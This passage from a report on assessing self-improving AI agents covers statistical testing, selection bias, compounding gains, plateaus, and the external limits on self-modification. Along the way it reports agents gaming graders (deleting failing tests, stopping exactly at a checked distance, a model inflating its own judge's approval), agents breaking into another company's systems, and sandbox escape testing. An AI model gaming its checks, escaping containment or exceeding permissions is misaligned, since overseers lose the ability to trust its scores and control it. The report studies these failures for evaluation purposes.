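or 9.4 points. As a rule of thumb, the true gain probably lies within two standard errors of the measured one, which here means between −6 and +31 points. (With only eight bugs, the proper range is somewhat wider.) The new version may be much better or slightly worse, and this test can't tell which.

Pairing the results by bug still made the estimate much more precise. An unpaired analysis would have a standard error of 18 points and would need nearly four times as many bugs to match the paired test's precision.

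The formula treats each bug as one observation, even though each version made 32 attempts, because attempts at the same bug tend to succeed or fail together. More attempts per bug would reduce some of the noise, but adding bugs usually helps more. If the differences stayed as spread out as they are here, about 20 bugs would be enough to put a 12.5-point gain two standard errors above zero.

Fan and colleagues also gave both models the same random seed, a number that sets the random choices in an answer. Even then, running the same weights twice sometimes produced different answers. A single answer that changes from wrong to right is therefore weak evidence that an edit caused the change.

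They used a permutation test to judge the average gain. If an edit has no effect, the difference on each problem is as likely to be positive as negative, so they randomly flipped the signs of the differences 100,000 times. The $p$-value is the proportion of those trials in which the average gain was at least as large as the observed one. A small value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a gain.

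### Reading the weight-editing results

Fan and colleagues tested four of the 27-billion-weight model's edits on 490 held-out problems, with eight answers per problem. The first row below comes from an early session. The others come from eight later sessions, in which the researchers' software tested each finished edit on reserved practice problems before the model decided whether to submit it.

| Edit | Gain in the practice check | Gain on held-out problems | $p$ |
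|---|---|---|---|
| Early session: weakened a direction at layer 8 | No such check | +1.1 | 0.038 |
| Session 1: raised a bias in 7 layers | +2.5 | +0.5 | 0.25 |
| Session 2: reversed a direction at layer 63 | +6.6 | +4.0 | below 0.00001 |
| Session 8: raised a bias in 48 layers | +2.5 | +6.6 | below 0.00001 |

The 95% range for the gain in session 8 is 5.0 to 8.1 points, which implies a standard error of about 0.8, so the gain is more than eight standard errors. For session 2, the range is 2.3 to 5.7 points, and the gain is between four and five standard errors. Chance is not a plausible explanation for either gain.

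The evidence for the 1.1-point gain is much weaker. With four tests at a 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false success can be as high as 20%. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0125. The layer 8 edit, with a $p$-value of 0.038, misses that threshold. The edits from sessions 2 and 8 would pass even if the threshold were divided by the number of sessions that this model began on its own weights. The researchers planned the layer 8 test as a single question, so someone who cares only about that edit can use the 0.038 without correction. But they tested only for improvement, and a test for a change in either direction would roughly double the $p$-value and put it above 0.05.

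All four tests use the same set of answers from the original model as their baseline. If those answers happened to score below the model's true average, every edit would look slightly better than it is. With 3,920 answers, this effect should be less than one percentage point, and results on a separate set of 200 held-out problems support the two large gains. The original model scored 53.5% on those problems, and the edits from sessions 1, 2 and 8 scored 57.8%, 62.3% and 63.0%. Session 1's edit beat the original model by 4.3 points in this smaller, first test but by only 0.5 points in the larger one.

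The practice checks were also a poor guide to how well the edits worked. Sessions 1 and 8 had identical practice results, a gain of 2.5 points with a standard error of 1.2, yet one edit was nearly worthless and the other was the best of all. The layer 8 edit gained 7.3 points on 39 practice problems that the model had also used to find it. The practice tests limited answers to 4,096 tokens instead of 16,384, which may explain some of these discrepancies. Either way, an assessor shouldn't accept a system's own practice scores as the size of its gain.

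The other five sessions ended without an edit. In three, the model rejected everything it had tried. In two, it kept an edit until the practice check showed a gain of only 0.2 points, with a standard error of 1.2, and then withdrew it. Withdrawing the edit was sensible, but a fair average has to include all five sessions. If each counts as zero, the average gain over the eight sessions is about 1.4 points. The 6.6-point gain is real, but a company planning to run one session should base its expectations on the average.

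Fan and colleagues listed all eight sessions. They also disclosed two earlier sessions that used a slightly different procedure and produced no edits, and three sessions that they stopped early. Without this information, nobody outside the project could calculate a success rate.

### Finished answers and mathematical ability

An answer in these tests counts as wrong if the model is still reasoning when it reaches the token limit. Overall accuracy is therefore the share of answers that finish multiplied by the share of finished answers that are correct. The published figures allow both to be calculated:

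| Model | Answers finished | Correct among finished answers | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.4% | 86.1% | 57.2% |
| With the session 2 edit | 71.2% | 86.1% | 61.3% |
| With the session 8 edit | 73.9% | 86.3% | 63.8% |

The middle column hardly changes. If the session 8 edit had only raised the share of finished answers, the overall score would have been 63.7%, almost exactly the actual result.

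The improvement is useful to someone who uses the model under this limit, because the model answers more questions and its answers are as reliable as before. But the figures give little reason to think the edited model can solve problems that the original couldn't solve under a higher limit. They don't rule this out, since the extra answers probably come from harder problems, and staying at 86% on a harder mix might take a little more skill.

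Running the original model with a higher token limit would help to show whether the edit made it better at mathematics. If the original then matched the edited model, the edit would only have reduced the number of tokens it needed. A second baseline would be software that detects when an answer is repeating itself and prompts the model for a final result. In one case, the original model wrote the same sentence 549 times. But only 5.6% of its answers ended in such loops, while 33.6% hit the token limit, so this fix could recover only some of the lost answers.

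### The best of many versions

Choosing the best of many versions makes luck look like progress. Suppose a company creates 80 versions of an agent, all equally good, and tests each on 200 tasks. If every version has a 50% chance of success on every task, the standard error of one version's score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} \approx 0.035$$

or 3.5 points. Most versions will score between 43% and 57%. The highest of 80 such scores lies, on average, about 2.4 standard errors above the middle, so the winner will appear to be 8 or 9 points better than it is. (If some tasks are easy for all the versions and others impossible, the scores vary less and the effect is smaller.)

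A fresh test removes this illusion. If the company gives the winner 200 new tasks, its expected score is 50% again, because its luck on the old tasks has no effect on the new ones. The new score will also have an error of 3.5 points, but it is as likely to be too low as too high. Chen and colleagues cite a real example from a study of automated model training called Athanor. The researchers retested 23 top candidates, and 19 of them had a first score higher than the average of their later ones.

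A log of accepted changes can be just as misleading. Chen and colleagues analyse a process that accepts any version that scores higher than the current one, in a case where no version is actually better. The process will still accept about four of 99 proposals on average. The company would then have logged four successive improvements, even though its agent is no better than the one it started with.

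Luck of this kind can't explain a 30-point rise, such as the one from 20% to 50% that Zhang and colleagues reported for the Darwin Gödel Machine. At a success rate of 20%, the standard error on 200 tasks is 2.8 points, so the best of 80 equally good agents would gain about 7 points by luck. Many agents attempted only 60 tasks, but even then luck would add only 12 or 13 points. Luck also doesn't build up over generations, because a new version inherits its parent's code but not its score. Selection could still account for a few of the 30 points, and changes that suit those tasks could account for more. The gain was smaller on the full Polyglot benchmark than on the sample that guided the search, which also suggests that such effects inflated the measured improvement.

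#### Reusing one test safely

A system that proposes changes every day quickly uses up fresh test problems. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to keep using the same set. The usual corrections for multiple tests account for picking the best of several candidates and for testing often, but they assume that earlier test results did not influence the design of later candidates. This is rarely true of a self-modifying system.

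Their method, REUSE, keeps the scores hidden. After each round, the system learns only whether the evaluator has accepted a candidate and, if so, which one. To make that decision, REUSE looks at the $M$ tasks on which the current version and the candidate had different outcomes. If the candidate won $n_+$ of them, the $p$-value is the chance of at least that many heads in $M$ tosses of a fair coin:

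$$p = P\left(\text{Bin}(M, \tfrac{1}{2}) \geq n_+\right)$$

REUSE then demands stronger evidence as the search goes on. In round $t$, after $q$ accepted changes and with $K$ candidates per round, the error allowance for one comparison is

$$\delta = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(q+1)(q+2)\,\binom{t-1}{q}\,K^{q+1}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the risk of ever accepting a change that doesn't help. The last two terms count the candidates in the current round and the different sequences of decisions that could have led to it. They cover everything the system could have learned from the evaluator's decisions.

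Suppose $\alpha$ is 5%, each round has eight candidates, and half of each allowance goes to the coin-toss test and half to estimating the size of the gain. In the first round, a candidate with no losses needs 11 wins. By the tenth round, after two accepted changes, such a candidate needs 30.

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on programs that classify types of forest cover. A small language model proposed up to eight changes per round for 200 rounds, and the researchers ran the experiment 30 times with a test of 2,000 examples and 30 times with one of 10,000. Up to 20.7% of the changes accepted under other methods failed to improve results on a large separate set of examples, compared with none under REUSE. The final programs from REUSE were within 0.04 points of the best alternatives. However, a company with only 200 old bugs to test on will seldom see a candidate win on 30 and lose on none,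 so it would do better to save some recent bugs for one final comparison.

### How often studies run these tests

Chen and colleagues checked how many studies of self-improving AI report this kind of evidence. They searched the preprint server arXiv for papers submitted up to 17 October 2026 with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract, and found 173. Studies qualified if they ran a process in which an AI system's own outputs or experience led to lasting changes, tested the outcome and claimed an improvement. Chen and colleagues excluded surveys, pure theory and proposals that nobody had run, but kept studies whose process had failed. This left 114 studies, and the main results cover the 90 that described their own system as recursively self-improving.

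The audit separates five claims that papers often treat as one. One is that the final system is better, and the other four are about the process that made it.

| Claim | Evidence the audit looked for | Studies reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| The final system is better than the first | A test on tasks that played no part in any selection | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| Gains accumulate over successive rounds | Tests of intermediate versions | 27 of the 45 that make the claim (60%) |
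| The process gives gains repeatably | At least two complete runs, each with a separate test | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| The procedure for making improvements got better | Earlier and later procedures applied to the same starting system on the same budget | 4 of the 26 that make the claim (15%) |
| Those improvements in the procedure grow over time | Repeated comparisons of that kind, with total costs | Not counted |

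Of the 36 studies without a fully untouched test, 14 also used the test tasks for selection, for instance to pick the best version. Five used separate test tasks for only part of the main result, eight didn't explain how the test tasks related to the search, and nine reported results only on the tasks used in development. In 66 studies (73%), the researchers reported only one complete run or didn't say how many they did. Most studies compared their system with a baseline, but only 33 (37%) used the same budget for both.

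These percentages probably overstate how carefully the field tests its systems. An AI assistant did most of the classification, and an independent human reader then classified a random sample of 30 studies without seeing the assistant's decisions. A third reader settled the 177 disagreements and sided with the human in 174. Of the 22 studies in the final sample that called their own system recursively self-improving, ten (45%) had untouched test tasks and three (14%) had tested repeated runs. These counts are small, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the true share with untouched tests may well be closer to half than to 60%.

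The audit covers only what papers report, so it may miss tests that researchers ran but left out. It also misses work that avoids the phrase "recursive self-improvement". But the gap doesn't seem to be limited to recent papers that use the phrase. Among 20 established works on self-improvement, most of them outside the search, 25% tested repeated runs and 20% matched budgets. A single run can still produce a useful system, and repeating one is expensive when it involves training models. But a single run doesn't show how often the method works, which a buyer who wants to use it needs to know.

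### Higher scores without better work

Even a repeated, budget-matched test on new problems measures only what its grader checks. If the grader looks only for failing tests, a coding agent can raise its score by deleting a failing test without fixing the bug. In the Darwin Gödel Machine work, Zhang and colleagues saw an agent raise its score without doing the task better.

Chen and colleagues describe a robotics study by Jiaming Wang in which the system accepted a new skill only after several checks, including new scenes and a held-out task. After 123 rounds, the robot had never completed the target task. One of the checks asked whether the robot had come within a certain distance of an object, and the system had learned to stop exactly at that distance. Testing in separate scenes didn't help because the same faulty rule applied there.

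AI graders can fail in a less visible way. In another study cited in the audit, a model trained on the verdicts of its own judge. The judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers, so using another company's model as the judge would not have exposed the whole problem.

Chen and colleagues express this as a simple formula. Let $b$ be the part of a score that comes from the development grader's bias, such as a liking for long answers, and let $\lambda$ be the extent to which the final grader shares that bias. The expected overstatement of the gain is

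$$\lambda \left(b_{\text{final}} - b_{\text{start}}\right)$$

If self-modification has made the answers longer, and one grader's preference for length inflates their scores by 10 points, a final grader with half that preference will overstate the gain by 5 points. Adding more test problems will make the overstated gain look more precise without correcting it.

The best protection is a final check that works differently from the one that guided the changes. For mathematics, this could be a list of known answers that the system can't read. For the booking agent, a programmer could take ten bugs that only the new version appears to fix and try to reproduce each one by hand.

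## Testing whether gains build on one another

Even if the booking agent's improvement survives all these checks, its owners can't conclude from a before-and-after test that it will gain as much or more next year, because the test doesn't show how the next improvement will come about. Compounding, in which one improvement makes the system better at producing the next, needs separate tests.

### Four claims in one phrase

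"It keeps improving itself" can mean at least four things. The weakest claim is that the model improved itself once, and comparing the old and new versions on held-out tasks is enough to support it.

The claim that gains build on one another can also mean that several improvements came in a row, for example that an agent fixed 10 old bugs in March, 12 in June and 14 in September. Checking this requires a held-out test of every version. Even if each version does better, the agent may have followed the same procedure each time and simply had more turns.

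A stronger claim is that the improvement procedure itself has improved, so that the September agent is better at improving agents than the March agent was. To test this, the company would give both the same starting agent, budget and information, and compare what they produce. If each worked on its own current version, the September agent would face the harder problems that its predecessors had left unsolved. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) calls a positive result "recursive gain", meaning that the system has helped to build a successor that can make a similar further improvement with less work, or a bigger one with the same resources. The October 2026 audit found that few of the studies that needed this comparison reported it.

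Improvement accelerates only if such gains continue from one generation to the next and are large enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the work. Evidence for this would be a series of same-start comparisons, along with the total resources used in each. Dates alone are not enough because, as *From Grind to Grasp* points out, progress can speed up in calendar time even while each further improvement takes more work, for instance when more people work in parallel.

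### A model of shrinking and growing gains

Suppose the first round of self-modification gains $g$ units, and every later round gains $r$ times as much as the round before. The total after $n$ rounds is

$$G_n = g + gr + gr^2 + \dots + gr^{n-1} = g\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

for any $r$ other than 1. When $r$ is below 1, $r^n$ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches $g/(1-r)$. When $r$ is exactly 1, each round adds another $g$. With a first gain of 10 units:

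| $r$ | Total after 3 rounds | Total after 10 rounds | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17.5 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 24.4 | 44.6 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 27.1 | 65.1 | 100 |
| 1 | 30 | 100 | None |
| 1.1 | 33.1 | 159.4 | None |

The value of $r$ depends on two opposing effects. The agent may get better at improving itself, while the remaining improvements get harder to find. If each round makes the procedure 20% more effective, but an unchanged procedure would have gained 30% less than the round before, $r$ is 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84. The gains then shrink even though the improvements build on one another. Whether gains shrink or hold steady is therefore only weak evidence about whether the procedure has improved. The same-start comparison separates the two effects.

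*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) builds a fuller model of AI research around the same balance. Its "reproduction number" compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, the effects of an improvement grow over later development cycles, and when it is below 1, they fade. In the model, the number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can be fast for other reasons while the number is below 1.

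### Why three rounds are not enough

Suppose an agent starts at 30% on a test and gains 10 points in its first round. After three rounds it will reach 54.4% if $r$ is 0.8, and 60% if $r$ is 1. These two cases are harder to tell apart in practice because the assessor has to estimate the true first gain from the same noisy scores.

The natural check is to subtract the third gain from the first. The result should be 3.6 points if $r$ is 0.8 and zero if $r$ is 1. It depends on four scores, and on a test of 200 problems each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the four errors are independent, the standard error of the result is

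$$\sqrt{4 \times 3.5^2} = 7$$

points, about twice the difference the assessor is looking for. Making 3.6 points equal to two standard errors would take roughly 3,000 problems. Giving every version the same problems should reduce that number, but no number of problems removes the luck in the modification process itself. One run may hit on a good idea in its third round and the next run may not.

Adding rounds helps much more. After ten rounds, the two values of $r$ give totals of about 45 and 100 units, which are easy to tell apart. But an agent that starts at 30% can gain at most 70 percentage points, so it can't reach the higher total.

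### Scores with a ceiling

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) compares such a score to an exam marked out of a hundred, where the most anyone can still gain is the marks they have not yet earned. If the gains have a finite total, they must eventually shrink towards zero, however good the system has become at improving itself.

An agent's score might rise from 60% to 80%, then 90%, then 95%. Its gains in points halve each round, so $r$ is 0.5. But its failure rate also halves each round, which seems like steady progress. Both descriptions are correct, but neither shows how well the agent would do on harder problems.

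A score with a floor can mislead in the opposite direction. If an agent's answers are in a format the grading software can't read, the agent scores zero however good the answers are. Fixing the format then produces a very large first gain, which makes later progress look like a slowdown.

Measures without a nearby limit avoid some of this. The company could record how much computing time each version needs to make the same further improvement, or move to harder bugs before the scores bunch together at the top. However, *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* warns that a system that endlessly optimises a score with no upper limit against a fixed set of tests will end up fitting those tests, while the real quality of its work may fall.

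### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own code, but it can't edit the step that decides what to change next, which people designed. *HYPERAGENTS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes that step editable too. Its system combines a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which modifies agents, in one program. The meta agent can rewrite any part of that program, including itself.

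The researchers started with a crude program. Its task agent passed its input to a language model once and returned the response. Its meta agent received the code, the earlier test results and the number of rounds left. The language models stayed frozen, and the system could not change the tasks, the tests or the rule for choosing which version to modify next. The researchers ran each arrangement five times and reported the median.

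In coding, 80 rounds raised the score on the full Polyglot benchmark from 8.4% to 26.7%, about the same gain as the Darwin Gödel Machine's. Making the procedure editable therefore gave no visible advantage in coding, perhaps because an agent that programs better is already better at modifying programs.

The other two tasks separate these skills. In paper review, agents predict whether a machine-learning conference accepted a paper. In robot reward design, they write the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements during training. The agents practised on formulas for walking forward, and in the final test they had to write one for raising the robot's body as high as possible.

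| System, after 100 rounds | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent (before any rounds) | 0% | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 71.0% | 0.372 |
| Same, with the meta agent fixed | 0% | 0.213 |
| Same, without an archive of earlier versions | 0% | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, original | 0% | 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted to these tasks by hand | 59.0% | 0.348 |
| Existing solution designed by people | 63.0% | 0.348 |

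The robot result is more impressive than the numbers alone show, because Hyperagents nearly always wrote formulas that made the robot jump, while the hand-adapted system often wrote ones that only made it stand tall. Even so, Hyperagents' lead over the hand-adapted system was not statistically significant on either task.

The starting agent scored zero on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Random guessing would get about half of these accept-or-reject decisions right, so most of the rise from 0% to 71% could have come from putting the answer where the software expected it. The scoring rule also exaggerated the differences between systems. The researchers developed both skills in the same runs, and an agent that failed a short initial check on either task received zero for the remaining practice problems on both.

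### Testing the learned procedure in a new domain

Zhang and colleagues then ran something close to the same-start comparison. They froze meta agents that had developed during the paper-review and robot runs, then gave each one 50 rounds to produce task agents for the unfamiliar job of grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. They measured the gain in test score from the first task agent to the best one.

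The original meta agent achieved a median gain of zero, while experienced meta agents, working with the task agents from their earlier runs, achieved 63 points. To separate the two agents' contributions, the researchers paired each experienced agent with the original version of the other. An experienced meta agent that began with the original task agent still gained 62 points, while an experienced task agent under the original meta agent gained 10. Meta agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine, which followed a fixed procedure for choosing changes, gained nothing.

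The system's code suggests that its record-keeping had improved. The meta agents had written a routine that tracked scores across versions and a memory that stored conclusions about them. According to one note, version 55 was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, version 64 was better balanced, and the next step was to combine them.

This is good evidence of a better improvement procedure, but the mathematics grader also began at zero because of its output format. An experienced meta agent that had learned to look for formatting faults would have had a large advantage from that alone, and the experiment can't show how much of the 63 points it explains. A stricter test would start from a grader that already produced readable answers.

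The evidence for continued compounding is much weaker. When the meta agents went on modifying themselves for 200 rounds on mathematics grading, the experienced ones reached 64% and the inexperienced ones 61%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Experience seems to have given an early lead that mostly disappeared as the others caught up. In one run that started from a strong grader designed by people, accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

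*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) makes a bolder claim, that gains compound. Its system works in successive terms, each starting from the version that the previous term released, and it can also update the improver, the part that makes the improvements. The project defines a plateau as beginning in the first term that gains no more than 1.5 points. The plateau began in term 4 when the improver stayed the same and in term 5 when the system could update it. The updates also raised the final level. In the gain-ratio model, this looks like a higher $r$ that is still below 1.

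*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey*, the broadest review of the field, similarly concludes that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones, but that existing studies do not establish that improvement reliably accelerates.

### Where gains level off

In most experiments with several rounds, the first round or two produce most of the gain. *CoEvoBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked five leading models to act as researchers. Each had 24 hours and four graphics chips to improve a small agent by revising its harness, training its model, or both. In runs that improved the agent, the first version submitted for scoring typically delivered about three-quarters of the total gain. That version produced the largest single gain in 25 of the 28 successful runs that passed a review for cheating.

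Some slowing is inevitable when progress is measured by new records. If ten equally good attempts came in random order, the tenth would have a one-in-ten chance of being the best so far. To account for this, Xiao and colleagues shuffled the order of the versions within each run. New records were more common than in the shuffled runs during the first half of the work that followed the initial version, but not during the second half.

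One reason is that the parts of an agent depend on each other, so improving one part can cancel an earlier improvement to another. In one run, a round of training helped the agent solve five more tasks than the untrained model. After a change to the harness, the same trained weights solved four fewer, and the researcher had to train again to recover the advantage.

*CoEvoBench* is limited as evidence about compounding, however, because the model acting as the researcher didn't change. A finished model such as GPT-6 Astra worked on improving a single, much smaller one, so the slowdown doesn't show what would happen if the improver also got better.

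Other studies find the same pattern with different methods. *Rehearse* (2026) analyses logs from AutoSOTA, an automated research system. In the first two rounds, 70% of the proposed changes helped, and those improved the result by 3.6% on average. From the sixth round on, 43% helped, by 0.3% on average. Assuming the system discards changes that don't help, the average gain per proposal fell about twentyfold, from about 2.5% to 0.13%. Over five rounds, that would correspond to an $r$ of about 0.55. In *ImProver 2* (2026), a model learns to restructure formal mathematical proofs by training on its own selected output, so its weights change as well. Most of its gain came in the first two or three rounds, after which the results levelled off or got worse.

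The last version in a run is often not the best. *RSIBench-Data* (2026) reports 23 cases in which an agent kept working after reaching its highest score. In 18 of them, the agent finished below that score. A company that automatically installs the newest version would have replaced its best version with a lower-scoring one in those 18 cases.

#### Gains that cancel each other

Another problem for deployed agents is that their work changes. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, gave agents blocks of 50 tasks of one kind, followed by blocks of another, without announcing the switch. They compared three methods of self-modification, all using the same frozen model, and tested each agent on every kind of task after each block.

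| Method | What it changes | Gain on a task type just after practising it | Gain at the end, all task types |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | A store of notes, with the closest match retrieved for each task | +3.3 | +2.5 |
| GEPA | A strategy section in the system prompt | +6.2 | +3.7 |
| Meta-Harness | Prompt, memory, skills and control code | +2.2 | +1.4 |

(The gains are average percentage points over four sequences of tasks.)

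The agents learned, but later lessons displaced earlier ones. In one sequence, the first block rewarded the agent for asking the user about missing details, and the second penalised unnecessary questions. GEPA gained 15.5 points on the first kind of task and then rewrote its prompt to act without asking. By the end, only 2.5 points of that gain remained. The booking agent could make the same mistake if it learned in spring to ask customers for missing customs codes and then spent a month in summer handling orders that already included them.

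Storing separate notes helped when the tasks were very different, because the agent rarely retrieved a note from the wrong domain. It failed when similar requests needed opposite responses. At the end of that sequence, the agent retrieved a note from the block in which nothing was missing for 52% of the tasks with missing details.

These results show that an agent's successful lessons can't be added up to give its total improvement, but they don't show that the agents had run out of things to learn. An assessor should retest old tasks after each new round and count only the gains that remain.

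### What the statistical-limits theorem says

A theorem in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) concerns when a self-modifying learner can keep a particular guarantee. It is easy to misread as a proof that self-improvement has to stop.

The guarantee is that, given enough examples, the learner will find a rule nearly as good as the best one available to it, whatever distribution the examples come from. For any desired accuracy and confidence, someone must be able to state in advance how many examples are enough. Whether such a number exists depends on the capacity of the learner's family of possible rules. The usual measure of capacity, the VC dimension, is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way.

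Polynomials show why capacity matters. Rules that answer "yes" whenever a polynomial of degree $d$ is positive can match any pattern of answers on $d+1$ points. With degree 9, they can fit ten coin tosses perfectly, so a perfect score on ten examples is no evidence about the eleventh. If the degree is fixed, more examples solve this problem. But a self-modifying learner might raise the degree whenever that improves its fit. Each increase would look justified, yet there would be no limit on the family of rules the learner could end up with.

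Wang and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds if and only if there is a finite limit on the capacity of all the families of rules the learner could reach by modifying itself, taken together. Limiting each family separately isn't enough, because the learner uses the data to choose among them. For example, a family with only one rule has a capacity of zero, but a learner that can choose among enough such families can fit anything.

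The link between capacity and evidence comes from a standard bound. With high probability, the gap between a rule's error on the examples and its true error is at most

$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{K+\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

where $K$ is the capacity, $m$ is the number of examples, $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the bound fails, and $c$ is a constant. If self-modification quadruples $K$, the learner needs up to four times as many examples for the same assurance.

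The proof assumes that examples are drawn independently from a source that never changes, and that errors have a maximum size. It analyses one kind of modification at a time and ignores the amount of computation required. Like a Gödel machine, the learner in the model changes itself only after proving that the change will immediately raise its own measure of success.

Wang and colleagues also propose a safeguard with two gates. A change must improve results on separate validation data by a set margin, and the new rules must stay within a family with a capacity limit set beforehand. With high probability, each accepted change lowers the true error by at least some amount $\tau$, so the number of accepted changes can't exceed the total possible reduction divided by $\tau$. If the error starts at 30%, the best rule in the family has an error of 10%, and $\tau$ is 2 percentage points, the learner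 can make at most ten accepted changes. This limit is another example of the exam-score ceiling, and it applies only while the task and the permitted family stay the same.

The theorem doesn't predict when present systems will plateau. A system can lose its guarantee for the worst possible source of data and still succeed on real data, and Wang and colleagues note that large neural networks often do far better than such guarantees would suggest. The theorem's assumptions also fit a deployed agent badly, because the booking agent's work changes with the season and the software, and its own earlier fixes affect which bugs it sees next.

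A finite limit doesn't help much either. If the booking agent's model always gave the same answer to the same input, and its harness could hold at most one megabyte of text, the agent's capacity could not exceed about 8 million, the number of bits in the file. That satisfies the theorem, but a useful guarantee based on that limit would need many millions of examples. The practical lesson is only that the more freedom an agent has to change itself, the more fresh test problems it takes to trust the result.

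### Whether the plateaus are temporary

These plateaus may reflect the design of the experiments more than the limits of self-modification. Researchers usually froze the underlying model, kept the same tasks and stopped after a few rounds or a day. Stronger improvers also do much better. In *CoEvoBench*, GPT-6 Astra closed more than four-fifths of the gap between the starting agent and a well-equipped reference system, while three of the other four models closed less than a third. An agent that stops improving with this year's model might therefore improve further with next year's.

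Poor feedback can also cause a plateau. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) describes a training system that treats a plateau as a possible sign that its tests no longer provide useful information. When the gain per added unit of data stays below a threshold, the system switches to a more detailed diagnosis of failures, then to harder problems, then to related tasks. If the plateau ends after such a switch, it was not caused by a limit on the model's ability.

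Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, provide an estimate for AI development as a whole. They ask whether better AI speeds up AI research enough to sustain an acceleration without more staff or computing power. Their condition multiplies three quantities: the return to research effort, the effect of AI capability on that effort, and the effect of more efficient algorithms on capability. They put the first at about 1 and the last at about 6.5, so the acceleration sustains itself if

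$$1 \times x \times 6.5 > 1, \qquad \text{or } x > 0.154$$

In words, each one-point rise on a standard index of AI capability would have to make research at least 15% more productive. The rough estimate for the period since coding agents arrived is 9%, and it has been rising. The inputs are very uncertain, but the upward trend favours the view that the plateaus will end.

The reply is that, in the gain-ratio model, doubling the first gain doubles the ceiling, but only a change in $r$ can remove it. Even Astra, which made the largest first jump in *CoEvoBench*, had increasing difficulty making further gains. If an agent improves again only when its provider supplies a new model, the new gain should be credited mainly to the provider's research. It counts as the agent's own compounding only if the agent's earlier improvements helped produce that model.

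Even a real acceleration may not last. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one part of a process until another part limits the whole. If two necessary steps cost the same and AI makes one of them free, the total cost falls by half but no further.

The evidence so far favors the reply for individual deployed agents, because no experiment described here shows their gains growing from round to round. The argument that plateaus are temporary is stronger for the field as a whole, where the models themselves keep changing. An assessor can investigate the cause of a particular agent's stall directly. Testing the agent on harder problems will show whether the old test was too easy to register further gains, and giving it more detailed reports of its failures may restart them. If neither helps, the company can give the stalled agent and its first version the same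 fresh starting point and budget, and see whether the stalled agent is better at making improvements.

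## Finding out what limits the change and who must approve it

A bound is a limit on how far self-modification can go. An agent that has stopped improving because further gains are hard to find may start again as soon as its provider supplies a stronger model. If it has stopped because it can't write to the rest of its own files, it won't improve further until somebody changes the permissions, so only this second bound is likely to hold next year. It is useful to ask of any bound what would happen if the model became much more capable overnight and nothing else changed.

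### Limits enforced from outside

An external limit doesn't depend on the model's behavior, because something other than the model enforces it. For instance, the booking agent can't edit the weights of a hosted model because the files are on the provider's computers. In the last two rows of the table, however, only the model's own behavior prevents the change.

| Limit | What enforces it | If the model becomes more capable |
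|---|---|---|
| No access to the weights | The provider's servers, or file permissions | Holds, unless the agent can order fine-tuning or break the security |
| No route to deployment | Credentials that the agent doesn't have | Holds on the same condition |
| A test the agent can't edit | A separate program and account | The agent can't change the test but gets better at exploiting its gaps |
| A spending cap | The billing system or the harness | Holds, but each dollar buys more |
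| Human sign-off | Deployment software that refuses unapproved versions | Holds, but the reviewer may understand less of each change |
| A reset to the original version | The software that starts each session | Holds, and gains can't accumulate |
| Lack of skill | Nothing | Disappears |
| Good behaviour | Training and instructions | May get better or worse |

In the experiment in which a model edited its own weights, every session began with the original weights, as The Rio Times points out. This reset is easy to overlook, but it prevented any session from building on an earlier gain. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) removes this limit. Its agent works on tasks during a "day" and examines itself during a "night", when it has access to its own weights, a record of the day's work and the ability to run practice tasks with and without an edit. By the end of the night, it either edits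 its weights or leaves them unchanged, and all later work starts from the resulting weights. No stronger model advises the agent, and the only outside signal is whether it completed each task. The main remaining check is a test on reserved tasks, so an assessor would want to know whether the agent can access those tasks or the code that grades them.

External limits can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. A sandbox is a closed-off environment that restricts what a program can reach. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape the sandbox. A sandbox that contained last year's model may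 not contain this year's, and the only way to know is to test it with a model at least as capable as the one it contains.

Some external limits are harder for an agent to get around than others. An agent can't misuse a password that isn't stored on its machine, but a read-only folder gives weaker protection if the agent's account can change that setting. For the booking agent, the simplest check is to log in with the agent's own account and attempt the forbidden change on a harmless copy. If the operating system blocks the change, the limit is external. If the change goes through, the agent could make it too and so far just hasn't tried.

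### Limits that depend on the model

A model's lack of skill can be mistaken for a safeguard. In the weight-editing experiments, the largest model succeeded without any change to its permissions, while the smallest had the same tools but made no edits because its code rarely ran.

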